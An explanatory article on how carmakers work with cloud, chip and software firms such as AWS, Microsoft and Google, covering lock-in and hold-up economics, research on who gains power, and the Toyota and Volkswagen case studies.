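# Carmakers' alliances with technology companies for AI and cloud services, and the conflicts over control

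## Why carmakers work with software and cloud companies

Carmakers now rely on other companies for much of the software in their cars and much of the computing that supports it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the data centres that connected cars send data to. Nvidia and Qualcomm sell the processors that run the screens and driver assistance. Google and Apple supply maps, apps and voice control, and in China Huawei and Baidu sell complete driving systems. Many of these companies are larger than the carmakers they supply. Some of them, like the carmakers, want the data from the car, a place on its screen and a share of whatever the driver pays after buying it, so an alliance that begins as a purchase can turn into a dispute over control.

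Cars had electronics long before carmakers worked with software and cloud companies. In *The Transformative Impact of Software Defined Vehicles on the Automotive Industry*, Tike, Atluri and Moavenzadeh cite the 1968 Volkswagen Type 3, whose fuel injection used an analog control unit from Bosch, and the 1979 BMW 7 Series, arguably the first car with software.

### From specified parts to software

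For decades, a carmaker wrote the requirements for a part, a Tier 1 supplier engineered it, and the carmaker fitted it into the car. Tier 1 suppliers sell finished systems, such as brakes or dashboards, directly to carmakers. Each system came with its own small computer, called an electronic control unit, and the supplier set its software permanently. As carmakers added features, the number of control units in a car grew into the hundreds.

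This arrangement suited the carmaker because it alone knew how the whole car fitted together, it could put the next model's wipers out to tender, and suppliers had no direct contact with drivers. But carmakers often could not change the code they had bought. This became a problem during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022. Tesla rewrote some of its firmware and switched to other chip manufacturers, while older carmakers struggled to do the same because their code was scattered across closed units.

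A software-defined vehicle is a car whose functions depend mainly on software and can change after the sale. *Software-Defined Vehicle Ecosystems in Transformation* (Hietala, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 25 studies, uses a similar definition, but the industry has no agreed wording. Tike and colleagues interviewed executives at carmakers and Tier 1 suppliers and got different definitions even from people in the same company. Most of the definitions shared some technical features: a few powerful computers replace the many small ones, the software no longer depends on one particular piece of hardware, and the carmaker can send changes through the car's mobile connection (an "over-the-air update"). The interviewees agreed that Tesla's Model S, from 2012, was the first software-defined vehicle.

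These changes give suppliers a different role. Suppliers of sealed boxes had finished most of their work when the car left the factory, but suppliers of updatable software have work to do for as long as the car is on the road. In the United States that is 16.6 years on average, whereas phone makers usually provide about five years of security updates. The carmaker is responsible for software reliability, cybersecurity and data privacy, and has to integrate code as it once integrated parts. Tike and colleagues found carmakers bringing suppliers in much earlier than before, sometimes with one company's engineers working in the other's offices. They warn that after that, changing supplier in the middle of a car's production will not be easy. Some of these close partners are the old Tier 1 suppliers, and others are technology companies that could stay in business without the car industry.

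### The layers of a connected car

Chips are the bottom layer. Infineon, Renesas and NXP are the traditional suppliers. Qualcomm and Nvidia came later, with powerful processors for screens and automated driving, and they are growing much faster. In the 2024 financial year, automotive revenue rose 55% at both companies, to $2.9 billion at Qualcomm and $1.7 billion at Nvidia, while Infineon's rose 2% and NXP's fell 4%. The choice of chip limits what later updates can add, because an over-the-air update can't replace a processor. Moving software tuned for one company's chip to another's also takes work.

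The operating system runs on the chips and divides memory and processor time among programs. Carmakers can build on Linux, which is free and open source, adopt Google's Android Automotive OS, which runs in the car without a phone, or write their own, as Toyota has done with Arene. Whoever maintains the operating system decides how programs access the hardware and how long old versions receive fixes.

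Middleware is the software between the operating system and the applications that carries data and commands from one program to another. Drivers never notice it, so carmakers are fairly willing to share it. The AUTOSAR consortium publishes standards for it, and the members of an open-source project called Eclipse S-CORE are writing a common base that carmakers don't need to compete on. The choice of interfaces in this layer also affects how much control a carmaker has. A carmaker that defines the interfaces can swap one supplier's feature for another's, because every feature has to fit them. If it accepts a supplier's private interfaces, any later supplier has to work with those or start again.

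Driving software steers, brakes and keeps the car in its lane. Nvidia and Mobileye sell it, Tier 1 suppliers write parts of it (Valeo provides BMW with a controller and some of the code), and Tesla writes its own. The company that writes the software shapes how the car behaves in traffic, and needs recordings from the road to improve it. Drivers will also pay for it monthly. In the price list that Tike and colleagues compiled, Ford charged $49.99 a month for its hands-free system, BlueCruise, and General Motors charged $25 a month for Super Cruise after an initial three years paid up front.

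The infotainment system is the screen and the software behind it for navigation, media, voice control and apps. A carmaker can write the software itself, use Google's Android Automotive, or let the driver's phone take over the screen through Apple CarPlay or Android Auto, which is known as phone projection. Forrester's *The Race To Put Cars In The Cloud Is … Confusing* (2021) explains that with projection the software runs on the phone or in the cloud and has no real connection with the car's own systems, whereas a driver whose car runs Android Automotive uses Google's software to turn up the heat. Whoever controls this software decides which map opens first, whose app store takes a commission and which voice assistant answers the driver.

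Carmakers also use cloud providers, which rent out computing, storage and AI services from their data centres. The largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. AWS reported in December 2025 that BMW's system for remote services handles more than 16.6 billion requests a day from 24.5 million connected cars, or nearly 700 per car. A cloud provider has a strong influence on the carmaker's running costs and on whether the service stays up, but much less on what the driver sees. Outsiders can learn little from the announcement of a cloud deal until the use is clear, because carmakers buy cloud services for many purposes. Forrester's list runs from office software and crash simulation to factory control and the training of driving systems, and a carmaker may well use a different provider for each.

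AI models are now a separate layer of technology. Carmakers mostly access them through a cloud provider, which sets the price and decides which versions to offer, but a model can also run inside the car. Google Cloud adapted a speech model to the multimedia processors in Toyota's cars so that voice requests still work in a tunnel, according to Carmudi's *Toyota expands partnership with Google Cloud, eyes AI-powered speech services*. Toyota uses the model as one component of a Toyota-branded assistant.

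The customer account is at the top. It is the login a driver uses to accept terms, store a payment card and buy subscriptions. It may belong to the carmaker, or the driver may sign in to the car with a Google or Amazon account. An executive at one of the largest US carmakers told Tike and colleagues that the company had to measure its market by cars in operation instead of cars sold per year. A carmaker can only earn money from cars in operation if it can reach their owners, and it needs the account to do that.

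### One battery reading, from sensor to app

An electric car's battery might be at 62% charge at 8:15 a.m. Sensors in the battery pack measure voltage, current and temperature, and a control unit calculates the charge from them. The unit puts the figure on the CAN bus, a shared wire through which the car's control units exchange data, and a modem sends it out over the mobile network.

From there the battery reading would take much the same route as emergency messages from Toyota and Lexus cars, which AWS describes in *How Toyota migrated Its Safety Connect telematics services platform*. A private line takes the message from the mobile network into the data centre. A queue holds it until a small program can process it, and a database stores the result. In the emergency service, the message then appears on a call-centre agent's screen. The battery reading appears when the owner opens the phone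 app, which fetches the latest figure from the carmaker's server and displays 62%. Just Auto reports that Toyota Connected, Toyota's software and data company, lets owners watch the battery and schedule charging in this way.

A car's data is stored on the cloud provider's disks, but the carmaker usually controls access to it, because the carmaker holds the keys to the database and runs the interface through which outsiders can request data. *Geotab And Toyota Connected Establish Global Alliance*, a June 2026 press release on Field Technologies Online, describes one such arrangement and mentions no cloud provider. Geotab, a fleet-tracking company, wanted data from Toyota vehicles, so it made an agreement with Toyota Connected and will get the data through Toyota Connected's interfaces.

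Legal rights to the data are also separate, because they come from statutes and contracts. In the EU, the Data Act gives the car's user a claim to the data no matter who stores them. Someone with both access and a legal basis can still use a reading in a way the driver never expected. The same 62% battery reading can be used to time tonight's charging or help engineers find a weak batch of cells. Anyone who combines it with a year of other readings can also learn a good deal about when the owner leaves home. General Motors shared its customers' driving data with the data broker LexisNexis. Customers objected when they found out, and GM cut its ties with the firm.

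### What each side wants

Carmakers most urgently need more people who can write this software. Tike and colleagues report that older carmakers still struggle with it, and that the executives they interviewed blamed their own organisations more than the technology. The executives described separate departments, long rounds of consensus, and a lack of anyone with a view of the whole. Spending money doesn't fix these problems quickly. Woven by Toyota, a subsidiary set up to develop such software, worked on Arene for more than five years before the system reached a car in May 2025, and at launch it covered two of the four planned areas.

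The other problem is cost. An operating system or a driving system costs about as much to write for one model as for fifty, so a supplier that sells to many brands can spread the expense more widely than a single carmaker can. Carmakers are also paying for electric drivetrains at the same time. Ford tried to build FNV4, a common software architecture for its electric and petrol cars, but gave up after rising costs and delays.

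Renting cloud services is also faster than building them. According to AWS, Nissan gave more than 5,000 developers a shared software platform on AWS and cut testing time by 75%. Automated driving requires additional AI computing capacity that few carmakers would want to own. In January 2026, Amazon's *Advanced AI and cloud infrastructure* described how the supplier Aumovio had turned to AWS for help with the millions of road scenarios its systems must process.

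Carmakers also believe that buyers expect these features, but the evidence is mixed. Close to 40% of US respondents told McKinsey they would change car brand for better connectivity, according to MongoDB (2025), which has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells databases to carmakers. Buyers may still be unwilling to pay for such features. BMW dropped its subscription for heated seats in 2023 after customers protested at paying $18 a month for hardware already in the car, and an executive whom Tike and colleagues interviewed mentioned a survey in which 75% of respondents said they would pay nothing for AI features.

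The most obvious motive for technology companies is cloud revenue. AWS charges by use, so it earns more from every additional connected car and every driving model in training. A carmaker can also help a technology company develop a product for other carmakers. AWS developed data-management software with BMW, which was to use it first, and planned to make it available to other carmakers afterwards, according to Amazon's *AWS and the BMW Group Collaborate* (2022). Chip and software firms earn money on each car. Google, Apple and Amazon also want people to use their services for more of the day, for example by talking to Alexa or following Google's map on the way to work. Amazon and carmakers share the revenue from putting Alexa in the car, Tike and colleagues report. Data are also valuable to technology companies because traffic maps, speech recognition and driving software all improve with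 use.

Carmakers and technology companies have compatible aims in the lower layers of the technology, where carmakers want to cut costs and technology companies have products to sell, but they compete for the same customer through the car's screen and the user's account.

### Toyota and AWS, an ordinary cloud deal

Toyota's alliance with AWS is limited to the lower layers of the technology, mainly infrastructure. Just Auto reports that Toyota signed its first agreement with AWS in 2017, to analyse data from connected cars, and widened it in August 2020. AWS would supply the infrastructure and some engineering help for Toyota's Mobility Services Platform. Toyota (2020) said it would collect the data and use them for vehicle design, car sharing, maintenance notices and insurance priced on driving behaviour. Toyota pays AWS for the computing it uses. According to AWS, the platform came to handle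 18 billion transactions a month, and the design Toyota chose lowered its costs by 70 to 80%.

With its emergency service, Safety Connect, Toyota took back the software and the contact with drivers but continued to rent the computers. Until 2019 a large outside supplier ran the system behind the service, and that system was up about 93% of the time, Zack Hicks, then head of Toyota Connected, said in SAE International's *Toyota taking software-first approach to connected-car architectures* (2021). At that rate, a service people use after a crash is down about 25 days a year. Toyota Connected wrote a replacement, Drivelink. Its chief operating officer, Steve Basra, said the reason was control over the whole customer experience. Toyota also began selling Drivelink, and Mazda was an early customer.

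The service has also changed cloud hosts. Hicks claimed 100% uptime for the new platform in 2021, but database problems led Toyota Connected to move the service to AWS in 2022, which took four months according to KMWorld's *MongoDB Atlas transforms Toyota Safety Connect*. The previous host was probably Microsoft. Toyota had founded Toyota Connected on Microsoft's Azure (Toyota, 2016), and the "Express routes" in AWS's description of the old design resemble the name of an Azure product, though AWS does not name the previous host. AWS puts downtime since the move at 0.01%, or under an hour a year. By 2025 the service covered more than 10 million vehicles in North America, according to Twilio's *How Toyota Connected North America is pioneering technology for life-saving outcomes*.

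Since then Toyota's use of AWS has spread well beyond cars on the road. By mid-2026 AWS listed a data lake in which Toyota looks for vehicle defects, a customer call centre, coding tools, and the transfer of old mainframe programs that run 90% of Toyota's supply chain operations. An AI assistant for dealers, built on AWS's model service Bedrock, was answering more than 7,000 queries a month at the end of 2025, and Toyota planned a 2026 version that could also check local stock. Toyota also uses AWS's competitors. Microsoft's *Toyota is deploying AI agents to harness the collective wisdom of engineers* describes a set of AI agents that Toyota's powertrain engineers use on Microsoft's cloud, and the speech model in the car comes from Google.

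According to a profile of Toyota's supply-chain computing in Technology Magazine (2026), the company's rule is that such partners bring scale and special skills, while Toyota owns the architecture and the outcomes. Any company would like to see itself this way, and nearly everything published about this alliance comes from Toyota, AWS or their suppliers, who are unlikely to publicize a dispute. The Geotab agreement and the 2022 move are better evidence of Toyota's control, because a dependent customer would find it hard to do either.

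### Outside options, lock-in and hold-up

Three ideas from economics help to explain why Toyota could move and why another carmaker might not. A party's outside option is what it would get if it left the deal, and a better option strengthens its bargaining position. Lock-in occurs when changing supplier has become costly for a customer. Hold-up occurs when one party demands better terms after its partner has made investments that are worth little outside the relationship.

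In an invented example, a carmaker and a technology firm can together offer a service that earns 300 euros per car. Without the deal, the carmaker would earn 120 euros from a simpler service of its own, and the technology firm would earn 60 by putting its engineers to work elsewhere. Cooperation therefore adds 120 euros to the 180 they would earn separately. If they split this gain equally, as bargaining theory often assumes, each earns 60 euros more than it would without the deal, so the carmaker gets 180 and the technology firm 120.

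Two years later the cars are in production, and the technology firm's software runs throughout them. To leave now, the carmaker would have to rewrite code, test everything again and perhaps change a chip, so its outside option has dropped from 120 to 20 euros per car. If the technology firm reopens the terms, the two outside options add up to 80, which leaves a gain of 220 to split. Each side gets its outside option plus half the gain, so the carmaker ends up with 130 and the technology firm with 170. Drivers get the same service at the same price, but the carmaker has lost 50 euros per car to the technology firm, or 50 cents for each euro that its outside option fell.

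A carmaker that expects this may refuse a deal that would benefit both companies. Suppose fitting the software initially costs the carmaker 30 euros per car. Under the original terms, it would keep 150 euros after that cost, more than the 120 it can earn alone, so it would sign. If it expects to end up with 130, it would keep only 100 and refuse, although the deal would have made the two companies together 90 euros per car better off. The technology firm can make the deal acceptable by paying part of the cost up front. Its own bargaining position may also weaken. If it has written code that fits only this carmaker's cars, and its outside option has fallen from 60 to 10, the new bargain gives the carmaker 155 and the technology firm 145.

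The carmaker has several defences, and the same invented figures show roughly what they are worth.

| Situation after launch | Carmaker's outside option | Carmaker gets | Technology firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked in, terms reopened | 20 | 130 | 170 |
| Contract still fixes the first terms | 20 | 180 | 120 |
| Portable software | 80 | 160 | 140 |
| Second supplier ready | 140 | 190, less the cost of keeping it ready | 110 |

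A long contract protects the carmaker only while it runs. If a model stays in production for eight years with even sales and the contract covers four, the carmaker averages 155 euros per car. Cars also outlast contracts, and someone has to supply security updates for a fifteen-year-old car at whatever price the two sides then agree. When the technology changes quickly, a long contract also keeps the carmaker from switching to a better supplier.

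Having a second supplier strengthens a carmaker's position the most, but it is expensive. If keeping one ready costs 15 euros per car, the 190 euros in the table falls to 175. The 15-hour AWS outage of 20 October 2025 gave carmakers a reason to consider that expense. *The Vulnerabilities of Connection*, published by Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, says there were no reports of widespread halts in car production. It attributes this partly to factories keeping their most urgent computing on site and partly to the outage happening at night in North America. It also says that few companies keep a full duplicate because they would have to store the data twice, pay for more network traffic and manage a much more complicated system. Using AWS for one job and Microsoft for another, as Toyota does, gives a carmaker experience with both and some leverage on price, but it does not keep the emergency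 button working when the cloud service behind it fails.

Portable software is the cheaper defence against dependence on one cloud company. Toyota Connected had built Safety Connect from components that run on any large cloud, including Kubernetes, which manages programs, and the MongoDB database. When it moved the service, it could copy the data while the old system was still running, shift the traffic gradually, and switch back if something went wrong. Toyota built the Mobility Services Platform, however, on Lambda and Kinesis, which only AWS sells. AWS attributes the 70 to 80% saving to that kind of design, but Toyota would have to rewrite a good part of the platform before moving it to another cloud.

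## What research says about who gains power

Lock-in and a weak outside option explain how a carmaker can lose out in a negotiation, but not how often carmakers are in that position. Researchers also disagree about where the industry is heading. Some expect large technology companies to rebuild the car around their own products, while others expect carmakers to absorb the new technology, as they did earlier ones, and keep running the industry.

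### The "platform ready" car

A platform is a technical base on which other firms build products, and its owner sets the terms of access. *Making the Car 'Platform Ready'* (Hind, Kanderske and van der Vlist, 2022) argues that companies such as Alphabet, Apple and Amazon are reshaping the car to fit their platforms, as platform companies earlier reshaped the web. For example, website owners added Facebook's buttons and login to their pages because visitors found them convenient. The owners kept their sites, but they had to follow Facebook's technical rules, and Facebook learned what their visitors were reading.

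Hind and colleagues say that technology companies are reorganising the car industry so that outside developers can write programs for the car and work on one piece without touching the rest. Under this arrangement, the car is always online and sends back data, and carmakers join the technology companies' partner programmes.

A technology company can gain power over carmakers without building a car or buying a carmaker. If most app developers write for Google's operating system, a carmaker with its own system has fewer apps, and its customers notice. If it switches to Google's system, developers have one more reason to ignore the remaining systems. Each carmaker's choice is sensible, but together these choices let Google decide how an app reaches the car's controls, what data it returns and when an old version stops working.

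Hind and colleagues drew on academic and technical literature, industry reports and the companies' initiatives. These sources are good evidence of what technology companies offer and how they would like carmakers to build, but weaker evidence of what carmakers have agreed to, because the two sides usually negotiate fees and data rights in private.

*In-house software development for software-defined vehicles* (Szalavetz, 2024) provides better evidence that carmakers cede control to technology companies, although Szalavetz mostly expects them to keep it. The study covers Volkswagen, Toyota, Stellantis, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo Cars, and draws mainly on company announcements and press reports. Several carmakers saw the danger that technology companies would come between them and their drivers. Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen invested in their own infotainment software, and Daimler,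 BMW and Audi jointly bought the map company HERE in 2015. But drivers wanted the services they knew from their phones, and most carmakers eventually turned to Apple and Google, and some to Amazon as well.

Google has since offered carmakers a version of Android Automotive that extends beyond the screen to the rest of the car, according to *Google expands Android Automotive with new SDV platform for full vehicle integration* (CBT News). Baker (2026) reported in July, in *Nexus SDV Platform Raises a New Question for OEMs*, that Google Cloud and the software firm Valtech Mobility had released the open-source core of Nexus, a framework that connects Android Automotive OS with Google's cloud services. Nexus isn't ready for production cars, and carmakers can run it alongside their existing systems. But a carmaker that builds on Nexus starts with a design that uses Google's operating system in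 the car and Google's cloud behind it, which is close to what Hind and colleagues mean by "platform ready".

Some carmakers take the parts they want from technology companies and refuse the rest, which weakens this account. Google licenses its maps, app store and voice assistant for cars as a bundle, separately from the operating system. MacDuffie, Jacobides and Tae (2024) report in *Revisiting Disruption* that many carmakers were declining that bundle in early 2024, and think that carmakers are in a much stronger position than Hind and colleagues suggest.

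### Carmakers that absorb the newcomers

MacDuffie and colleagues argue that consultants and investors have exaggerated the threat to established carmakers, and they test that predicted threat mainly on electric cars. An electric drivetrain has far fewer parts than a petrol one, so many analysts expected cars to become modular, like personal computers, with parts that connect through standard interfaces. Intel and Microsoft made the key parts of personal computers and took much of the profit, at the expense of PC makers. Battery makers looked likely to do the same to carmakers.

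Battery makers have so far not taken control from carmakers. Four of them held 77% of the world market in 2022, but carmakers still design and brand the cars, and they have drawn the battery makers into joint ventures and alliances. The battery has to work with nearly everything in the car that uses energy. Heating can drain it quickly, and a heavier car needs a bigger battery, which adds more weight. MacDuffie and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Murmann and Schuler, who mapped which parts of a car depend on which others and found more of these dependencies in electric cars than in petrol ones. Carmakers have a century of experience in managing such dependencies. A director at one of the five largest battery suppliers told the researchers that the firm had enough problems already and did not want to take on more than it could handle for now.

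BYD is an exception. It started as a battery maker, bought a carmaker, and by early 2024 led the world in combined sales of electric and plug-in hybrid cars. Investors also doubted the older companies. Tesla's market value had long exceeded the combined value of Volkswagen, Toyota, Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Honda. MacDuffie and colleagues reply that such valuations depend on a disruption that may never come.

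Some researchers see a pattern they call "Mark 3", in which newcomers still invent things, but established firms buy the newcomers, invest in them or ally with them, and learn enough to stay in charge. The name refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who first described innovation as the work of newcomers that destroy old firms (Mark 1) and later as the routine business of large firms (Mark 2). Carmakers have some protection while they learn. Cars can kill people, so carmakers carry heavy legal liability, and few newcomers want that liability or know how to get a car approved. Buyers also choose a car by its brand, and hardly any ask who made the battery.

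MacDuffie and colleagues think carmakers are much less well prepared for software than for batteries, though they call their evidence on software scant and tentative. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said that 150 companies had written the software in Ford's cars and that Ford could not understand it all. But carmakers' long-standing skill at integration may still matter. More connected functions make a car's parts depend more on one another and add to the work of integration, according to a British industry report, APC's *Software Defined Vehicle Value Chains* (2026).

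Carmakers have resisted most firmly over data. MacDuffie and colleagues cite a case study of a carmaker, given the pseudonym InnoCar, that first cooperated with Apple and Google, then limited the data that CarPlay and Android Auto could collect, and finally wrote its own apps. Wejo and Otonomo, two independent data brokers, hoped to pool and sell data from many brands, but carmakers were choosy about what they shared, and by 2023 Wejo was bankrupt and Otonomo had lost 95% of its value. Carmakers may have wanted the revenue for themselves, or few customers may have been willing to pay for the data; the paper leaves both explanations open. Either way, carmakers can refuse data to a start-up much more easily than to Google, whose maps drivers already use on their phones.

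MacDuffie and colleagues base this account on eight years of conversations with hundreds of executives, analysts and consultants, and on news coverage from 2012 to January 2024. Their informants were overwhelmingly American and European, which is a serious gap because some of the strongest evidence against their account comes from China. They mention in a footnote that the Chinese public calls certain models "Huawei cars", whatever the carmaker's brand. If people buy a car for Huawei's technology, the brand no longer protects the carmaker.

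Mark 3 also depends on carmakers learning from their partners. Szalavetz expected this too, and proposed that carmakers that built up skills by buying software or working with partners would later find it cheaper to bring the work in-house. The evidence went against this idea, as costs rose, launches slipped and software faults led to recalls. Volkswagen had planned to raise the share of software it wrote itself from under 10% to at least 60% by 2025. In 2023 it gave up trying to develop its core software entirely in-house and turned to partners, according to the International Energy Agency's *Vehicle software and software-defined vehicles*, which adds that BMW and Mercedes-Benz have had fewer problems.

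Szalavetz nevertheless concludes that carmakers have invested enough to stop their cars from becoming interchangeable hardware for other companies' software. That forecast may be right. The investments are easy to document, but the income was still mostly a target. General Motors, for example, expected software to bring in an extra $20 to 25 billion a year by 2030.

Chinese carmakers seem more willing than European and American ones to develop software themselves. In a survey of about 1,000 executives reported by Internet Info Agency (2026), 41% of Chinese carmakers had chosen to develop their core software technologies in-house, compared with 27% in Europe and 25% in the United States. The figures measure intentions, and Volkswagen's experience is a reason not to read them as evidence of success.

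### A review that finds both

Hietala and colleagues reviewed the academic literature and found support for both accounts. Their search of six databases returned 351 records. After removing duplicates and papers that did not fit their questions, they had 24, and they added one more from a reference list. The 25 studies date from 2021 to 2025.

Six of these studies support the finding that carmakers are gaining control by defining the car's architecture, managing the exchange of data and buying software firms. Ten, including two of the first six, support the finding that power is moving along the supply chain, partly towards software companies whose expertise carmakers need. Hietala and colleagues also cite five studies for the possibility that companies like Apple and Google will control access to the driver through the screen and the cloud.

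Both findings can be true. A carmaker may take software work away from a Tier 1 supplier and become more dependent on Google in the same year, in which case the supplier has lost power relative to both. The answer therefore depends on which companies a study compares, so counting the studies on each side does not settle who gains power.

Hietala and colleagues also write that carmakers and suppliers choose differently between outsourcing, collaboration and in-house work, and that this often creates conflicting goals and "power tensions". Their only source for this is Liu, Zhang and Zhao's *Impact, Challenges and Prospect of Software-Defined Vehicles*, a broad overview with no particular geographical focus, published in the journal *Automotive Innovation* in 2022. Hietala and colleagues report no interviews, contracts or disputes from it, and they give no count to support the word "often".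 The claim is plausible, since a carmaker that wants to write its own software and a supplier that wants to sell it software clearly have different goals. But it is safer to treat the claim as an expectation about incentives than as a record of what companies have done.

In their review, Hietala and colleagues also write that system integrators, the companies that make software from different suppliers work together, increasingly coordinate development across several carmakers. This claim has a weaker basis because it relies on a conference paper from Infosys, an IT company that sells integration services.

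Little of the literature deals with power. Most of the 25 studies that Hietala and colleagues reviewed are about technical matters such as architecture, standards and cybersecurity, and the reviewers rated eight of them as low in relevance. None focuses on the United States, though American carmakers often appear as examples. The review excluded industry reports and white papers, but five of the studies come from one trade magazine, *ATZelectronics worldwide*. Hietala and colleagues say there are still few empirical studies of governance and of how companies divide the value. They cite neither Hind and colleagues nor MacDuffie and colleagues, perhaps because both papers use other terms for the subject.

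The executive interviews by Tike and colleagues fill a little of this gap. They found close ties, which fit the idea that carmakers are becoming more dependent, though on their old Tier 1 suppliers as well as on technology companies.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

Much of the news about alliances fits both accounts, as Ford's history shows. Ford built an infotainment system with Microsoft that was bad enough to end in a class action. By 2018 a later system, the third version of Sync, was getting top ratings, but in 2021 Ford announced that it would use Google's software from 2023. For MacDuffie and colleagues this illustrates Mark 3, because an established firm brought in technology from outside. Someone who agrees with Hind and colleagues could say that Ford had a good product of its own and still ended up on Google's platform. Counting partnerships, or cars that run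 Android, will not help much in deciding between the accounts, because the numbers should grow under either one.

A contract's renewal reveals more about who holds power than its signing does. A carmaker that renews after five years and keeps its fees and data rights has probably kept its bargaining power, while one that accepts conditions it first refused has become more dependent. Companies rarely publish these terms, but lawsuits, competition investigations and stock market filings sometimes reveal them.

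Carmakers' attempts to leave would also help show who has power. A carmaker has a real outside option if it replaces a technology company's software and keeps its buyers, but not if it announces a replacement, pays for several years of work and then goes back. The cost matters too, since a carmaker might manage to leave only by spending more than it could ever earn from the service.

Data restrictions are a smaller version of the same test. InnoCar limited what Apple and Google could collect, then built apps that complemented theirs, which supports the view of MacDuffie and colleagues. If Google instead responded to such a limit by withdrawing its maps, and the carmaker gave in because drivers complained, that would be strong evidence for the "platform ready" account.

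Financial evidence has to show how carmakers and technology companies divide the income from each car. A chip company's automotive revenue can rise simply because carmakers buy more expensive chips, which alone gives it no hold over their customers. A more useful measure would be how much of a driver's later spending the carmaker keeps after paying its partners. In a hold-up, a partner exploits the carmaker's dependence to demand better terms. The same companies may go on doing the same work afterwards, so a study of who does what would find a stable industry even if the carmaker had lost much of its income from the service.

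MacDuffie and colleagues explain carmakers' resilience by their legal responsibility for the car, which they expect to keep carmakers at the centre even as software does more of the driving. That explanation would be tested if a technology company instead accepted responsibility for how the car drives, sold the service under its own name and bought vehicles from whichever carmaker offered the best price. Carmakers would still have factories and orders, but in that business they would be in much the same position as the suppliers that used to bid to sell them parts.

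## Volkswagen with Microsoft and Amazon: renting the cloud while building the software

In 2018 Volkswagen planned to rent computing from American cloud providers and to write its cars' software itself. It put the cloud services into use and renewed one of the contracts in 2025. The software cost billions of euros and arrived late. For its next cars, Volkswagen has turned to two electric carmakers, Rivian from the United States and Xpeng from China.

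### The Automotive Cloud

Volkswagen's supervisory board approved the agreement with Microsoft on 28 September 2018. The two companies would develop the Volkswagen Automotive Cloud to link cars, phone apps and customer services. Volkswagen (2018) said it would build all in-car services for its core brand on Microsoft's Azure, along with a platform for the whole group. It also said it would connect more than five million new Volkswagen-brand cars a year from 2020. That was about four-fifths of the 6.23 million cars the brand delivered in 2017. Volkswagen had recently announced that it was spending €3.5 billion on digitalising its fleet until 2025, according to DW's *VW, Microsoft to build connected vehicles*.

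Volkswagen also wanted to learn how a software company works. It set up a development office near Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, which it expected to grow to about 300 engineers, and Microsoft helped with hiring and project management. Microsoft described the office as a new Volkswagen legal entity, governed by an executive council of business and technical leaders from both companies. Such a council gives a cloud provider more influence than an ordinary seller of computing, because the provider's managers help decide how the customer builds on its product. Heiko Huettel, Volkswagen's head of connected cars, had no objection to the close relationship and wanted Volkswagen to become "the Microsoft of the automotive industry".

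Volkswagen kept the parts that drivers use most directly. It sold its digital services under its own name, Volkswagen We, and its subsidiary Carmeq was writing an operating system for the car, vw.os. Volkswagen (2019) reported that about 650 specialists were working on vw.os and on software for driver assistance and infotainment. Microsoft's product lead on the partnership, Dee Templeton, said the cloud would let Volkswagen deal directly with its customers, send them updates and sell them services in the car. Volkswagen paid for the computing, but neither company published the price.

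In 2020 Volkswagen gathered its programmers in a new in-house company, first called Car.Software Organisation and later Cariad. Cariad extended the use of Azure, planning a central database and development environment for automated driving on it, as Springer Professional reported. In 2021 it also chose Azure for the Cariad Service Platform, on which the group's brands run their connected services. By late 2023 about 800 developers were using the platform for more than 200 products, and the group had 14 million connected vehicles, according to Microsoft's *CARIAD creates a service platform for Volkswagen Group vehicles* (2023).

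Cars last much longer than most cloud products. In CARIAD's own account of the platform (2023), Microsoft vice president Dominik Wee said that software for cars has to last in the market for several decades. The partners' early plans included Skype in the car, but Microsoft closed Skype in May 2025, when the oldest cars in Volkswagen's electric ID. family were less than five years old.

### A second cloud for the factories

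Six months after the Microsoft agreement, Volkswagen chose AWS for its factories. Amazon's *AWS will power the Volkswagen Industrial Cloud* (2019) set out a plan to combine live data from all 122 of the group's plants, so that Volkswagen could track parts, monitor machine condition and find bottlenecks. The platform was eventually to include more than 30,000 facilities and 1,500 suppliers and partners as well. Fortune (2019) reported that about 220 specialists were to work on it and that the first functions were due by the end of that year. Volkswagen was under pressure to cut costs, and Herbert Diess, then its chief executive, wanted production outside China to become 30% more efficient by 2025.

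Progress was slower than the plan suggested. When Volkswagen and AWS extended the agreement for five years in 2025, the platform, by then called the Digital Production Platform, connected 43 of the group's 114 production sites. It had begun as a network for industrial partners, but Volkswagen Group now described it mainly as the "digital nervous system" of its own factories. Standard systems were bringing medium-term savings in the tens of millions. One program that coordinates the completion of vehicles was running at 13 plants, and AI had helped the Poznań plant cut its energy costs by 12%. These gains are useful but small for a company that makes nearly nine million vehicles a year.

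Volkswagen did not explain in its announcements why it chose two providers, but the agreements had different sponsors inside the company. Christian Senger was to run the Automotive Cloud as the board member for digital cars and services, while Oliver Blume, then head of Porsche, was responsible for production across the group. Microsoft offered Senger's side help with building a software organisation, and AWS offered Blume's side ready-made services for collecting data from machines. It seems more likely that each department picked the supplier that suited it than that Volkswagen planned to use the two providers as leverage against each other.

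The division of work between Microsoft and Amazon was never strict. AWS says that MAN, the group's truck maker, has used its cloud to connect vehicles since 2017. Cariad also kept location data from electric cars in Amazon's storage.

### What a second provider is worth

Volkswagen, like Toyota, gives each provider a different job, so AWS can't take over the car services when Azure fails. But a second provider can still limit what the first one charges. Suppose, with invented figures, that Volkswagen expects to run its car services for five more years and that moving them off Azure would cost €90 million. If AWS matched Azure's current price, Microsoft could raise the annual bill by up to €18 million before a move became worthwhile. If Volkswagen already had engineers who know AWS, a contract with it and fast data links to it, and these cut the cost of moving to €60 million, the limit would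 fall to €12 million a year. The second provider would then be worth up to €6 million a year to Volkswagen, even if the services never moved.

This depends on how similar the jobs are. An engineer who has managed access rights on AWS for a factory can do the same for a car service, but one who has used AWS to model welding robots has learned little that would help. Volkswagen also loses some of the discount that a single, larger contract might have brought.

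### What containers can move

How easily a carmaker can change cloud providers depends largely on how it has built its software. A container packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs, so that it runs the same way on any suitable computer. Kubernetes, the open-source system that Toyota Connected also used, starts the containers, replaces those that fail and adds more at rush hour. Cariad rents Kubernetes from Microsoft as a managed service, meaning that Microsoft installs and maintains it. AWS, Google and European providers such as OVHcloud and STACKIT also sell managed Kubernetes. Cariad can therefore move more easily than if it had written its programs for a system that only Microsoft sells.

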